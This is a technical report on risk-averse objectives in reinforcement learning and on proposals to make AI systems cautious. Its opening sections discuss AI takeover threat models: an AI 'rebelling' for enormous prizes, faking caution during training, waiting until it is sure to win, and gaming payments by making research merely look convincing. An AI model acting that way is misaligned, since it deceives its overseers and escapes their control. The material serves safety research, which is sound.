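That consistency leads the CARA agent to refuse a hundred bets that together gain $5,000 on average and have less than one chance in 2,000 of losing any money overall. Thornley and MacAskill concede that CARA preferences seem unwise to humans, but argue that an AI need not share human judgements about risk. Their argument shows why an AI might keep these preferences, but it gives no reason to use them for ordinary work, since a consistent agent can still turn down an excellent offer.

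They answer the worry about ordinary work by separating the AI's own resources from its employer's. Hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money, and developers could do the same with AIs.

### The case for keeping the distortion

A utility curve has to represent both how much an extra dollar is worth and how much the agent dislikes risk. Yaari's dual theory separates the two by representing risk aversion in the probability weights. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. Someone who takes a small sure sum over a small chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have no use for the larger sum.

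A robot's owner may value the hundredth parcel delivered as much as the first and still want the robot to avoid routes where it often gets stuck. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility, the owner can get that caution only by treating later parcels as worth less.

Anirudha Majumdar and Marco Pavone gave a more formal argument in 2017, in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* They proposed six axioms for measuring the risk of a random cost:

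- A plan that costs at least as much in every case is at least as risky.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount.
- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
- If two costs always rise and fall together, their combined risk equals that sum.
- Costs with the same distribution have the same risk.

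In terms of returns rather than costs, the measures that satisfy all six axioms are the distorted values with concave h. The CARA certainty equivalent satisfies only the first, second and last axioms.

The axiom about multiplication is the one to dispute. It is harmless when only the units change, since a robot shouldn't behave differently because its designer counts cents instead of dollars. CARA can satisfy the axiom in that case if the designer rescales α along with the rewards. The axiom is much less convincing when the real stakes change, because a loss a thousand times larger can bankrupt the robot's owner, which may be far more than a thousand times worse. A designer has good reason to accept the axiom when losses stay within a range the owner can easily absorb, but an AI that might seize unlimited resources is well outside that range.

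### Does caution learned at low stakes carry over?

Developers cannot train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so Thornley and MacAskill's proposal depends on how training with small prizes generalises. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained it on choices with prizes of up to $100, then asked it about gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In these questions, the "cooperate" option offered a better chance of a smaller prize, and "rebel" offered a lower chance of an enormous one.

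Before training, the model cooperated in about 2% of the astronomical cases. The rates after training were:

| Training method | Cooperation at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Worked examples of CARA reasoning | about 70% |
| Worked examples, some with exactly tied options | about 70% |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 52% |
| Adding a "risk aversion" direction to the model's internal activity | 39% |

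Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, but judged the results too inconsistent to provide a reliable failsafe. An AI that rebels in three cases out of ten is not safe, and the models were answering hypothetical questions that stated the probabilities.

One benchmark question shows how far the target differs from a distortion. The model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles, each of which loses all of it if it fails. The first wins $28,000 with probability 0.86, and the second wins $890,000 with probability 0.78. CARA with α = 0.01 favours the first because it has the smaller chance of ruin. Worst-of-three favours the second, valuing it at about $386,000 and the first at about −$7,700.

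Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach a general disposition instead of a format. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula. They gave the description to one copy of a model and trained a second copy, without the description, to match the first copy's responses. The training situations were open-ended and excluded menus with numerical probabilities.

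On the original benchmark, character training was competitive with training on the benchmark itself. Dhoot and colleagues also tested the models in other formats, for example by replacing probabilities with words or by making the model act through a software tool. There, the best character-trained versions of their two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for the versions trained on the benchmark. On their two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The comparison may be biased towards character training, since each "best" version was chosen from twelve. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate reward.

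Some models already become more cautious as stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues offered six models a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times an average amount, and varied that average from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average to avoid the gamble at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0% to 8%, while two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

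A pure distortion would give the same percentage at all stakes, while CARA with α = 0.01 would raise it from about 1% to 50% as the stakes grew. The larger models' answers fit neither pattern, but their caution rises with the stakes, which is evidence against a distortion alone. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models may be copying human caution about high stakes or may have learned it in safety training.

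### Training with real payments

Hypothetical choices may not shape what an AI does with real resources, so Thornley and MacAskill also propose *Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. The developer leaves the rewards of an ordinary training task unchanged but pays the AI according to the reward it earns, and lets it see the payments. Without discounting, and starting from no wealth, an AI that has earned total reward G has received

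−(1/α) ln(1 − βG)

dollars, where β sets the scale of payment and must be small enough to keep βG below 1. The utility of that money is exactly βG. A policy that maximises average reward therefore also maximises average CARA utility.

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a reward of 5 pays $69 and a reward of 9 pays $230. Ordinary training teaches the AI to prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 9 or 0, so it learns to take $69 over a gamble that pays $115 on average.

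Because the match is exact, an AI that cares only about reward and ignores the money would behave the same way throughout training, so good behaviour in training cannot show that the AI has become risk-averse in money. The AI also learns nothing about risk when the return can take only two values, because every risk attitude then favours a higher chance of the better value.

### Objections to the proposal

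Critics in online discussions of the proposal doubt that risk aversion would carry over to an AI that is already badly misaligned, since it could fake caution in training and rebel later. Thornley and MacAskill reply that developers could teach risk aversion early, before an AI understands its situation well enough to fake it. They point to an experiment in which 32 training examples taught GPT-4o to choose cautiously between gambles. The experiment shows that the behaviour is quick to learn, but not that it would outlast later training or a conflict with the AI's other goals.

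Another objection is that a cautious AI may wait until it is almost sure to win. A bolder one might try early and fail, which would give the world clearer evidence of danger than a deal struck inside a laboratory. Defenders of the proposal answer that an early attempt might succeed, and that cautious AIs could do useful safety work in the meantime. The value of the evidence from a failed attempt depends on whether governments and companies would act on it.

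Payment also works badly when nobody can judge the work. An AI paid for convincing safety research has a reason to make its research look convincing. Thornley and MacAskill suggest deferring some payments until people can evaluate the results. In their example, a five-year delay raises the necessary offer from $394 to about $633. The AI must still believe that its developers will be able to recognise good work and keep their promise.

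The most serious objection is that CARA utility has no lower bound. Because the AI would do almost anything to avoid a large loss, an outsider might control it with threats. The proposal's defenders reply that developers can watch the AI more closely than an outsider and can offer extra payment for reporting a threat. But the extra payment protects the AI only if the AI can use it to reduce the harm. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge a similar problem with instructions. If an instruction raised a very small risk of catastrophe a thousandfold, the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its payment in the worlds where the catastrophe happened.

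## Whether distorted objectives change the route around a hazard

On all four views, a cautious agent should sometimes take a longer route to avoid a hazard. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two routes. The short one returns 10 unless the robot crashes, which happens 5% of the time and returns −20. The long one always returns 7. The short route returns 8.5 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes it.

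### Where the switch happens

A crash is the worst outcome, so the distortion changes its weight from 0.05 to h(0.05). The distorted value of the short route is therefore

10 − 30 × h(0.05),

and the agent switches to the long route once h(0.05) exceeds 0.1. With CVaR this happens at any level below 0.5, and with the Wang distortion when η is above about 0.36. Worst-of-three gives the crash a weight of 0.143, so the agent switches, but worst-of-two falls just short at 0.0975.

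If the long route yields 9 instead of 7, the neutral agent takes it too. Only an agent that gives a crash a weight below 1/30 still prefers the short route. The best-of-two agent gives a crash a weight of 0.0025, so it stays on the short route, as does an agent with a Wang parameter below about −0.19.

| Objective | Weight of a crash | Value of the short route | Route if the long one pays 7 | Route if the long one pays 9 |
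|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two | 0.0025 | 9.93 | short | short |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 8.50 | short | long |
| Wang, η = 0.25 | 0.08 | 7.55 | short | long |
| Worst of two | 0.0975 | 7.08 | short | long |
| CVaR at 0.4 | 0.125 | 6.25 | long | long |
| Wang, η = 0.5 | 0.13 | 6.22 | long | long |
| Worst of three | 0.143 | 5.72 | long | long |

The value of the short route falls smoothly as the agent becomes more cautious, but the route changes in a single jump. The short route is worth 6.25 under CVaR at level 0.4 and −20 at level 0.01, so at both levels the agent takes the long route, which has a return of 7. An experimenter who compared only levels 1 and 0.6 would conclude that caution has no effect on the route, even though the agent switches routes between 0.6 and 0.4.

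A designer could also make the agent switch routes without a distortion, by increasing the penalty for crashing. A risk-neutral agent takes the long route once a crash returns less than −50. For a single known hazard, the two methods are interchangeable. A distortion is more useful when the designer can't list in advance everything that might go wrong, because it gives more weight to whichever outcomes turn out worst.

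Real hazards usually lie along a stretch of the route. Suppose the same 5% risk is spread over five equally dangerous steps. Under a Wang distortion with η = 0.3, the whole-episode objective gives a crash a weight of 0.089, so the agent takes the short route. The nested objective distorts the roughly 1% risk at each step, and the distorted risks compound to 0.104, so the agent takes the long route. With worst-of-n, both objectives give a crash the same weight, because raising each step's survival probability to the power n and multiplying the results is the same as raising their product to that power.

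### Three small grids

In *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Théate and Ernst (2022) built three nine-cell grids in which the safest path differs from the path with the highest average return. The agent starts in the middle of one side and moves one cell at a time, and every reward has a little random noise.

- In *risky rewards*, two goals are equally far away. One pays 0.3, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise. Each step on the way costs 0.1.
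- In *risky transitions*, two goals both pay 1 and each step on the way costs 0.3. After every move, a wind pushes the agent one cell to the left with probability 0.5. One goal is right beside the start, but the agent has to move against the wind to reach it. The other is farther away and easier to reach.
- In *risky grid world*, a trap lies on the direct path to a single goal worth 1. Entering the trap costs 0.2 with probability 0.75 and 2 otherwise, while every other step costs 0.2. The wind is weaker, with a probability of 0.25.

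Théate and Ernst compared a neutral agent, trained with DQN, with a cautious one that learned the return distribution. In each state, the cautious agent took the action with the highest value of half the average return plus half its 10% quantile. The two agents learned different paths on all three grids:

| Grid | Agent | Path | Average return | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rewards | Neutral | to the uncertain goal | 0.300 | −1.246 |
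| Risky rewards | Cautious | to the steady goal | 0.100 | −0.126 |
| Risky transitions | Neutral | against the wind | 0.703 | 0.118 |
| Risky transitions | Cautious | to the farther goal | 0.625 | 0.346 |
| Risky grid world | Neutral | through the trap | 0.347 | −1.030 |
| Risky grid world | Cautious | around the trap | 0.333 | 0.018 |

The cautious agent gives up two thirds of its average return on the grid with risky rewards, but only 4% on the grid with the trap. Its average of 0.333 on the trap grid is exactly what the left-hand detour should give. The wind blows to the left, so the edge of the grid stops it from pushing the agent off course along that side.

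The more common distortions would change the path too. Ignoring the noise, the choice on the grid with risky rewards is between a sure 0.1 and a gamble that returns 0.8 or −1.2. An agent takes the sure amount once h(0.25) exceeds 0.35. This happens with worst-of-two, with CVaR at any level below 0.71, and with a Wang parameter above 0.29.

Théate and Ernst's own objective is a distorted value whose h rises at half the normal rate up to 0.1, jumps by 0.5 there, and then continues at half the normal rate. This h isn't concave, and it gives any disaster rarer than 10% only half its true weight. In the two-route example, the crash gets a weight of 0.025 and the short route a value of 9.25. The agent would therefore take the short route even when the long one returns 9, whereas a neutral agent would take the long one. The agent looks cautious on the grids because the large losses there have a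 probability of 25%. Théate and Ernst also allow CVaR in place of the quantile. With CVaR at level 0.1, the crash would have a weight of 0.275 and the agent would take the long route.

An agent that optimises only a quantile ignores even more of the possible outcomes. At any level above 0.05, the crash has no effect on the value of the short route, and at any level below 0.05, only the crash does. Delage's slides show optimal policies for such agents on a hazard grid, at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The penalty is 1 for an ordinary step, 50 for a damaging cell and 0 for the goal. These agents have to update their quantile level as they receive rewards, so the best move from a cell can depend on how the agent got there. The slides also show a similar grid for nested expectiles, but those aren't distorted values, so the routes on that grid are not evidence about distortion.

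Direct tests of the standard concave distortions on hazard grids are harder to find. In *Distortion Risk Measure-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2024) trained agents on CVaR, the Wang distortion and the inverse-S curve, but their tasks were choosing lotteries and managing stock, which involve no routes. Théate and Ernst's results show that an agent can learn to switch to a safer path when a designer has put one within easy reach, but not how often real tasks offer such a path.

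### Robots among obstacles

A robot in open space can choose how far to stay from an obstacle, so its path can change gradually, though the change may be small. Suppose every extra 10 cm of clearance halves the chance of a collision and adds a fixed amount of time. An agent that doubles the weight of collisions then stays 10 cm further away. Worst-of-three adds about 16 cm, and CVaR at level 0.1, which multiplies the weight of a rare collision by ten, adds only about 33 cm.

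The rewards for ordinary driving and for collisions also determine how long a detour a robot will take to avoid danger. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot to follow waypoints past obstacles. The robot lost 0.02 at every control step and 10 for a collision, and earned rewards for progress and for reaching the goal. A step took about 0.15 seconds, so the penalty for a collision equalled the penalty for 75 seconds of driving. Counting only those two penalties, a risk-neutral robot should accept a ten-second detour to avoid a collision risk of 13% or more. At CVaR level 0.1, it should accept the same detour to avoid a risk of 1.3% or more.

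Choi and colleagues used CVaR and a power distortion. The power distortion is the same as worst-of-n, with n equal to one minus their risk parameter. They found that their method performed better and more safely than ordinary and distributional baselines, and that an operator could change the risk setting without retraining. They wanted an adjustable setting because a policy cautious enough to avoid scaring pedestrians might not go through a narrow passage.

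Off-road driving puts speed and safety in more direct conflict. *RACER* (2024) used CVaR to learn to drive fast over uneven ground, both in simulation and on a real vehicle. The researchers counted high-speed collisions and rollovers during training and measured the final speed. They expected fewer failures in training to help the vehicle end up faster, and their main result was fast driving with fewer crashes. But this system is cautious about what the agent doesn't yet know, whereas the return distributions discussed so far describe chance that remains after learning. An agent that slows down because a slope is unfamiliar may speed up again once it has experience with that slope.

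The mobile manipulation study by Groom and colleagues is the most detailed recent test of the Wang distortion and CVaR on a robot. They tested a simulated Toyota robot at Wang settings of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and at CVaR levels of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. For the navigation task, they ran 25 attempts in each of 32 unfamiliar environments at every setting. They recorded how often the robot succeeded, how often it touched the surroundings or the moving cylinder, and its total reward. For the cube pickup task, they recorded successes, timeouts, and the time until the robot succeeded or failed.

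Overall performance was close to that of neutral policies, and Groom and colleagues suggest that the many reward terms can hide the effect of risk attitude. The size of those terms may also matter. In the navigation task, the reward for reaching the target is 30 times the penalty for ending the episode in a collision. A robot that crashes mainly loses the chance of that reward, which it would also lose by running out of time. An agent trained on such returns therefore has little reason to prefer a timeout to a crash, however risk-averse its distortion is.

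A clearer difference appeared in the hard picking case where cautious settings improved the worst fifth of returns. Groom and colleagues repeated this case 800 times, with the cube far back on the table near the limit of the robot's reach. The risk setting changed the robot's timing more than its route, and risk-seeking settings led it to try to grasp the cube sooner. The robot earns reward for every moment it holds the cube at the target, so a quick grasp earns more reward, but some of these grasps were poor and the results varied more.

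The risk-seeking settings also had a higher average return than the neutral one in this case. A perfectly trained neutral policy has the highest possible average return by definition, so this lead comes from imperfect training or chance. In a related result, Groom and colleagues found that a policy trained on a mixture of risk settings and then set to neutral behaved differently from one trained only to be neutral, because the two had met different situations in training.

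Changing the risk setting was not enough to produce a safe route in Zhang and colleagues' simulated boat experiments. In their example routes, the boat controlled by the standard implicit quantile network hit something or left the permitted area at a range of risk settings. The boat can't observe the vortices, so situations with similar observations can lead to very different outcomes. At a low CVaR level, it also chooses actions using only the lowest part of its estimated return distribution.

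As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues score each action under a set of quantile weightings and keep the lowest score. The agent then takes the action whose lowest score is highest. Each weighting is a distortion, but taking the lowest of several distorted values need not amount to a single distortion. They found that this reduced collisions and raised success in several simulated environments with different vehicles. A route can evidently become safer when the agent uses more of its return distribution, even though a lower CVaR level, which uses less of it, is nominally more cautious.

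### When the safest choice is to stop or crash

The two-route example reproduces Choi and colleagues' worry about narrow passages if the long route is removed and the robot can stay where it is for a return of 0. Once h(0.05) exceeds one third, staying put is optimal under the robot's objective, so it makes no deliveries. This happens at CVaR levels below 0.15, at Wang parameters above about 1.21, and from worst-of-eight upward.

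Designers often penalise every step to discourage waiting, but this can make the problem worse. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, tested cautious agents on a grid with a goal that gave a reward of 35 and obstacles that gave a penalty of 35. Reaching either ended the episode. Each step that reached neither gave a penalty of 1, and an episode could last at most 35 steps. The agent could move diagonally, and 8% of the time a random move replaced its choice.

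This objective is the average return minus a penalty for volatility, measured as the squared gap between each reward and the average reward at that step. It is not a distortion. Unlike a concave distortion, it penalises unexpectedly good rewards as well as bad ones.

Agents with little risk aversion took the quickest way through a narrow corridor. Of two equally short paths, they picked the one less likely to end in an obstacle by accident. The most averse agents headed straight for an obstacle. Wandering near the edge for the full 35 steps would have brought as large a penalty as a crash, and sometimes a larger one when a random move went wrong, so they did better by crashing immediately. Cacciamani and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, and perhaps more coherent than the long detours that other methods tend to produce.

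Moderately averse agents went through the same risky corridor, but when they could have reached the goal on the fourth move, they made two extra moves and entered it on the sixth. Random moves delay the agent in many episodes, so an agent that enters the goal as early as possible collects 35 on the fourth move in some episodes and nothing on that move in others. This makes the reward at that step volatile. By the sixth move, the agent can reach the goal in nearly every episode, so the reward at that step is more predictable if it waits until then to enter.

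Cacciamani and colleagues tried two other penalties. The first no longer punished windfalls. Under it, some fairly risk-averse agents took a longer, safer path to the goal, but other agents still made needless moves. The second, based on exponential utility, removed the round trips but left some unnecessary steps. Their neural-network method might never show the problem, because it has trouble finding such small improvements near the goal.

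The delay would not raise a distorted value, because the two wasted steps lower the return, and a plan that returns less at every quantile never has a higher distorted value. The deliberate crash could still raise it. If the CVaR level is below the chance of crashing on every route to the goal, CVaR averages only over crashes, and a crash after several penalised steps is worse than a crash at the start. The agent should then crash as soon as it can, apart from the noise in its moves.

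The problem arises when a disaster prevents further losses. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, use the gambler's ruin problem to argue that variance and CVaR can misjudge danger. A gambler bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin and must stop when the money runs out. Gamblers closest to ruin have the least variable winnings because they have little left to lose.

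Suppose one gambler starts with $1 and another with $3, and each makes at most two bets. The poorer gambler goes broke half the time and the richer one never does. But the worst quarter of outcomes is a loss of $1 for the poorer gambler and $2 for the richer one, so CVaR at level 0.25 ranks the richer gambler's position as worse. Measuring final wealth instead of winnings corrects the ranking, because the CVaR is then $0 for the poorer gambler and $1 for the richer one.

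A robot designer can make the same correction by setting the penalty for a crash higher than the most the robot could lose by waiting until time runs out. In Cacciamani and colleagues' grid the two losses were equal, so a cautious agent that had stopped heading for the goal gained nothing by avoiding the obstacles.

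## Which distributions of reward the trained agents reach

Even when an agent takes a safer route, its returns may not change as expected. For a whole-episode objective, the expected change follows from the definitions. The policy with the highest possible CVaR at level 0.2 must average at least as much over its worst fifth of episodes as the policy with the highest possible average return, and its overall average can be no higher. A cautious agent should therefore have a shorter lower tail and usually a lower average. A risk-seeking agent should do better in its best episodes but also have a lower average. These predictions assume that training finds the best policy for each objective, which it often doesn't.

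### Equal averages, different distributions

While an agent is improving its policy, its estimate of the return distribution may never settle, even when its estimate of the average return does. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) proved in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that exact updates converge to the right distribution if the policy stays fixed.

In their example, a risk-neutral agent passes through one state and then chooses between a sure 0 and a bet. Suppose the bet returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chances, so it is slightly better on average. If the agent's estimates of both outcomes are 0.02 too low, the bet appears to average −0.01 and the agent prefers the sure 0. The next update records a sure 0 as the return from the earlier state. This reduces the largest error in the averages from 0.02 to 0.01 but raises the largest error in the distributions, measured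 as the average gap between quantiles, from 0.02 to 1.

Later updates correct this mistake, because only one policy is best. If the bet returns exactly 1 or −1, both choices average 0 and the estimate may never settle. Bellemare and colleagues describe a tie-breaking rule that picks the bet when the earlier state's estimate is a sure 0, and the sure 0 otherwise. Under this rule the estimated distribution alternates forever, while its average stays at 0. They proved that, in general, the estimates approach the set of distributions that an agent could produce by switching among equally good policies, but need not converge to any one of them. Ranking the tied policies in a fixed order makes the estimates converge to a single distribution.

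Under a distortion, the choice between two equally valued actions can change the value of earlier states, whereas it doesn't affect a risk-neutral agent's average. Zhou and colleagues show this with a variant of their example of two successive gambles, again with CVaR at level 0.1. After the first gamble, the agent chooses between repeating it and taking a sure −10. Both options have a CVaR of −10, so a greedy agent is indifferent, but the CVaR from the start is 79 if it gambles again and −20 if it takes the sure loss.

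Exact ties between policies are rare in practice, but near-ties have a similar effect because small estimation errors then determine which policy the agent follows. Two agents with the same objective and almost the same score can end up with very different reward distributions.

### Tests on small problems

The results of Muni and colleagues, who tested their whole-episode CVaR agents in a small grid world, match the theory most closely. A simulated robot loses 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes moves in a direction it did not choose. The researchers trained the agents ten times and ran 10,000 episodes with each policy. As the CVaR level fell from 1 to 0.01, the lower tail of returns got shorter. At low levels, the cautious policies had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral one.

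The agents switched to a longer, safer route at CVaR levels of about 0.5 to 0.6. In the same range, the learned policies varied more between training runs and differed slightly from those the researchers computed with a full model of the grid. Both effects would be expected, since the two routes have almost the same CVaR near the level where the best route changes.

Zhou and colleagues compared a greedy implicit quantile network with their own method, Trajectory Q-Learning. The Trajectory Q-Learning agent chooses actions based on the episode's history and estimates the return of the whole episode, including rewards it has already collected. In their grid world, each step gives a reward of −2, blue cells always give 20, yellow cells give 100 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, and orange cells give −100.

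The rewards favour an agent that can combine several gambles. At a CVaR level of 0.1, for example, one yellow cell is worth 0 because the worst tenth of outcomes are all failures. Three yellow cells together are worth 84, while three blue cells are worth 60. At the last choice, a greedy agent considers only that cell and takes the blue one.

The greedy agent in the experiment did settle on blue cells, while the history-based agent usually earned high returns and had a clearly higher CVaR. Lim and Malik's method, which also targets whole-episode CVaR, fell between the two. Zhou and colleagues write that the greedy agent's returns were always negative, which is puzzling because the six steps in the paths they list subtract only 12 in total, and a single blue cell would add more than that.

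Another experiment tested continuous control on Mountain-Car, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The car received a random penalty whose size and probability depended on how hard it accelerated. The history-based agent did much better than a greedy one under several risk measures when the penalty was large, and about the same when it was small.

This is weaker evidence about the objectives than it seems. Full acceleration is the predictable option because it always incurs the same penalty, while no acceleration incurs twice that penalty a quarter of the time. The history-based agent also received only the last ten steps, which is generally too few to work out how much reward it had collected. Its advantage may therefore come partly from the way it learned.

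### What caution did to a trading agent

Moghimi and Ku report enough figures to roughly reconstruct each agent's return distribution. In their trading task, simulated agents buy and sell an asset whose price tends to drift back to a long-run level. The worst-fifth column below is CVaR at level 0.2, and the next two columns are calculated from the CVaRs at 0.2 and 0.5 and the overall average.

| Agent | Worst fifth | Next 30% | Best half | All episodes |
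|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, whole-episode method | −1.36 | 0.96 | 2.83 | 1.43 |
| Worst-of-two, whole-episode | −0.62 | 0.86 | 1.75 | 1.01 |
| CVaR 0.5, whole-episode | −0.44 | 0.74 | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| CVaR 0.2, whole-episode | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Neutral, ordinary method | −1.76 | 0.77 | 3.04 | 1.40 |
| CVaR 0.5, greedy | −0.36 | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| CVaR 0.2, greedy | −0.17 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

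The whole-episode agents behave as the theory predicts. As they become more cautious, the worst fifth of episodes improves and the overall average falls. Most of that fall comes from the good episodes. The best half averages 2.83 for the neutral agent and 0.91 for the most cautious one.

At level 0.5, the greedy agent does slightly better than the whole-episode agent in its worst fifth and best half of episodes, but much worse in between. Those middle episodes count towards CVaR at 0.5, so the greedy agent scored lower on its own measure. At level 0.2, the greedy agent's worst fifth is better by 0.04, about as much as the results vary between training runs. It gives up a further 0.16 of its average, so a designer would probably prefer the whole-episode agent.

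The two neutral agents have almost the same average, but their worst fifths differ by 0.40. The worst-of-two agent scores 0.46 on its own objective and the neutral whole-episode agent scores 0.43 on it, although their distributions look quite different. A small error in learning could therefore have moved the worst-of-two agent a long way towards neutral behaviour without lowering its score on that objective much.

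In the option-selling task, whole-episode agents with lower CVaR levels used the option sooner. This raised the average of their worst fifth and lowered their overall average, again as predicted.

### When the cautious agent has the longer lower tail

The pattern breaks down on the harder task of landing a spacecraft in wind:

| Method | Trained for | Average return | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
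| Whole-episode | Average | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| Whole-episode | CVaR 0.5 | 23.3 | −12.3 |
| Whole-episode | CVaR 0.2 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Greedy | Average | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| Greedy | CVaR 0.5 | 21.7 | −22.4 |
| Greedy | CVaR 0.2 | 18.5 | −18.8 |

The greedy agents follow the predicted pattern, but the whole-episode agents do not. The whole-episode agent trained for CVaR at 0.2 does worse on that measure than the one trained for the average. Since the same method produced both, this can only come from imperfect training or chance. The difference of 5.4 is only about half its standard error if each figure averages five training runs, so it could easily disappear with more runs. Moghimi and Ku also tested another whole-episode method, built only for CVaR, but three of its five runs went badly.

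They suspect that the main cause is *blindness to success*, a known weakness of CVaR training. Because CVaR ignores returns above the cut-off, the agent may fail to learn what a good landing looks like. Luo (2024), in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk*, explains that policy gradient methods for CVaR learn slowly because they ignore most of the episodes they collect and because the gradient can vanish when the lower tail is flat.

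The tail of the return distribution can be flat early in training. If an agent with a CVaR level of 0.1 crashes in half its episodes and every crash returns −100, the 10% quantile is −100 and no episode falls below it. The CVaR gradient is therefore zero, and the agent gets no signal that landing is better than crashing, even though it lands in the other half of its episodes.

To remedy this, Luo mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, reasoning that an agent often needs to be cautious in only some states. The neutral part learns from every episode and steers the agent towards higher returns, which creates some variation in the lower tail for the agent to learn from. Luo found that this made learning much more efficient. Learning the return distribution can also help. On a simulated cliff walk, the method of Yu and colleagues found the best policy with far fewer samples than a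 method that estimated the gradient directly from episodes.

None of these trading, landing or grid-world comparisons directly tests the prediction that risk-seeking agents' reward distributions have a longer upper tail. Moghimi and Ku's objectives, for example, are all risk-neutral or risk-averse.

### The Atari experiment of 2018

The best-known test to include a risk-seeking agent comes from the paper in which Dabney and colleagues introduced implicit quantile networks. They trained greedy agents under several distortions on six Atari games (Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders) and compared their plain average scores. By that measure, no agent could have beaten a perfectly trained risk-neutral one.

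Both risk-averse agents beat the neutral one by a wide margin on Asterix and Assault. The more averse one, which used CVaR at level 0.1, did somewhat worse than neutral on Q*bert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking agent used a Wang distortion with η = −1.5 in this report's convention, which gives the worse half of outcomes only 7% of the weight. It did significantly worse than neutral on three of the six games. The agent with the prospect-theory curve did about as well as the neutral one.

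Dabney and colleagues had expected risk seeking to improve exploration. They left open why the risk-averse agents succeeded, but suggested that risk aversion might act as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which brings more reward in many games.

An example from Bellemare and colleagues shows how this could work. At one moment in Space Invaders, three of the available actions fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. Their agent's learned distributions for these actions assign significant probability to a return of 0, while the distributions for the safe actions resemble one another. A cautious agent gives that low outcome extra weight, so it has a stronger reason to avoid firing. But the more averse agent lost points on two games, including Space Invaders, so avoiding death can't fully explain its results.

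Later results give the idea only mixed support. A crash also ends the episode in Moghimi and Ku's landing task, but with every training method, the pure CVaR agents earned a lower average reward than the neutral agent. In Groom and colleagues' picking task, where quick grasps earn more reward, the risk-seeking settings beat the neutral one on average. Caution is more likely to help where reward depends on surviving than where it depends on speed. To test the idea on Atari, researchers could compare how long the agents survive and how many points they score per minute. If averse agents score higher only because they survive longer, their points per minute should be no higher than the neutral agent's.

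In their Atari experiment, Dabney and colleagues reported average scores but not the tails of the return distributions, so their results don't show whether the risk-averse agents had fewer very bad games. Bellemare and colleagues explain that the Atari simulator is deterministic and that most of the apparent randomness comes from the agent itself, because different situations can look the same to it, its policy keeps changing during training, and its estimates contain errors. A distortion on Atari therefore changes how the agent responds to its own limitations more than how it responds to chance in the game.

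### How caution can raise the average

Estimation errors can lead a risk-averse agent to a higher average return than a neutral one. Suppose a safe action always returns 9.2, while a dangerous one returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 9, only 0.2 lower. If a neutral agent overestimates the dangerous action's average by 0.3, it chooses that action. An agent that uses CVaR at level 0.1 compares 9.2 with 0, so a much larger error would not change its choice.

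The neutral agent is especially prone to this mistake because it picks the action with the highest estimate, and an estimate is often highest because it is too high. Estimates tend to have larger errors for actions with widely varying returns. A distortion that lowers the estimates for those actions can offset some of the overestimation, just as risk aversion seemed to compensate for a crude value formula in one of Ruszczyński and Zhang's tests.

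This works only when the dangerous action is worse on average, or nearly so. If its good outcome were 11 instead of 10, its average would be 9.9, and the CVaR agent would lose 0.7 on average each time it played safe. The gains on Asterix and Assault and the losses on Q*bert and Space Invaders would fit this explanation if risky actions earned more reward on average in those last two games, but average scores alone can't confirm it.

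### Neutral training that produces cautious agents

An agent can also become risk-averse without a risk-averse objective. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved this for *ε-greedy* learning, a widely used rule. The agent records the average reward from each action and usually picks the action with the highest average. With a small probability ε, it picks an action at random so that it keeps exploring.

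Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the risky action does well at first, the agent keeps choosing it, and further results soon pull its average reward back towards zero. If it does badly at first, the agent mostly stops choosing it, so the low average can go uncorrected and affect the agent's choices for a very long time.

Haupt and Narayanan analyse this as a random walk in the total reward the agent has received from the risky action. This total changes in nearly every round while it is above zero, but below zero it changes only when the agent explores the risky action, which happens with probability ε/2 per round. The walk therefore spends most of its time below zero.

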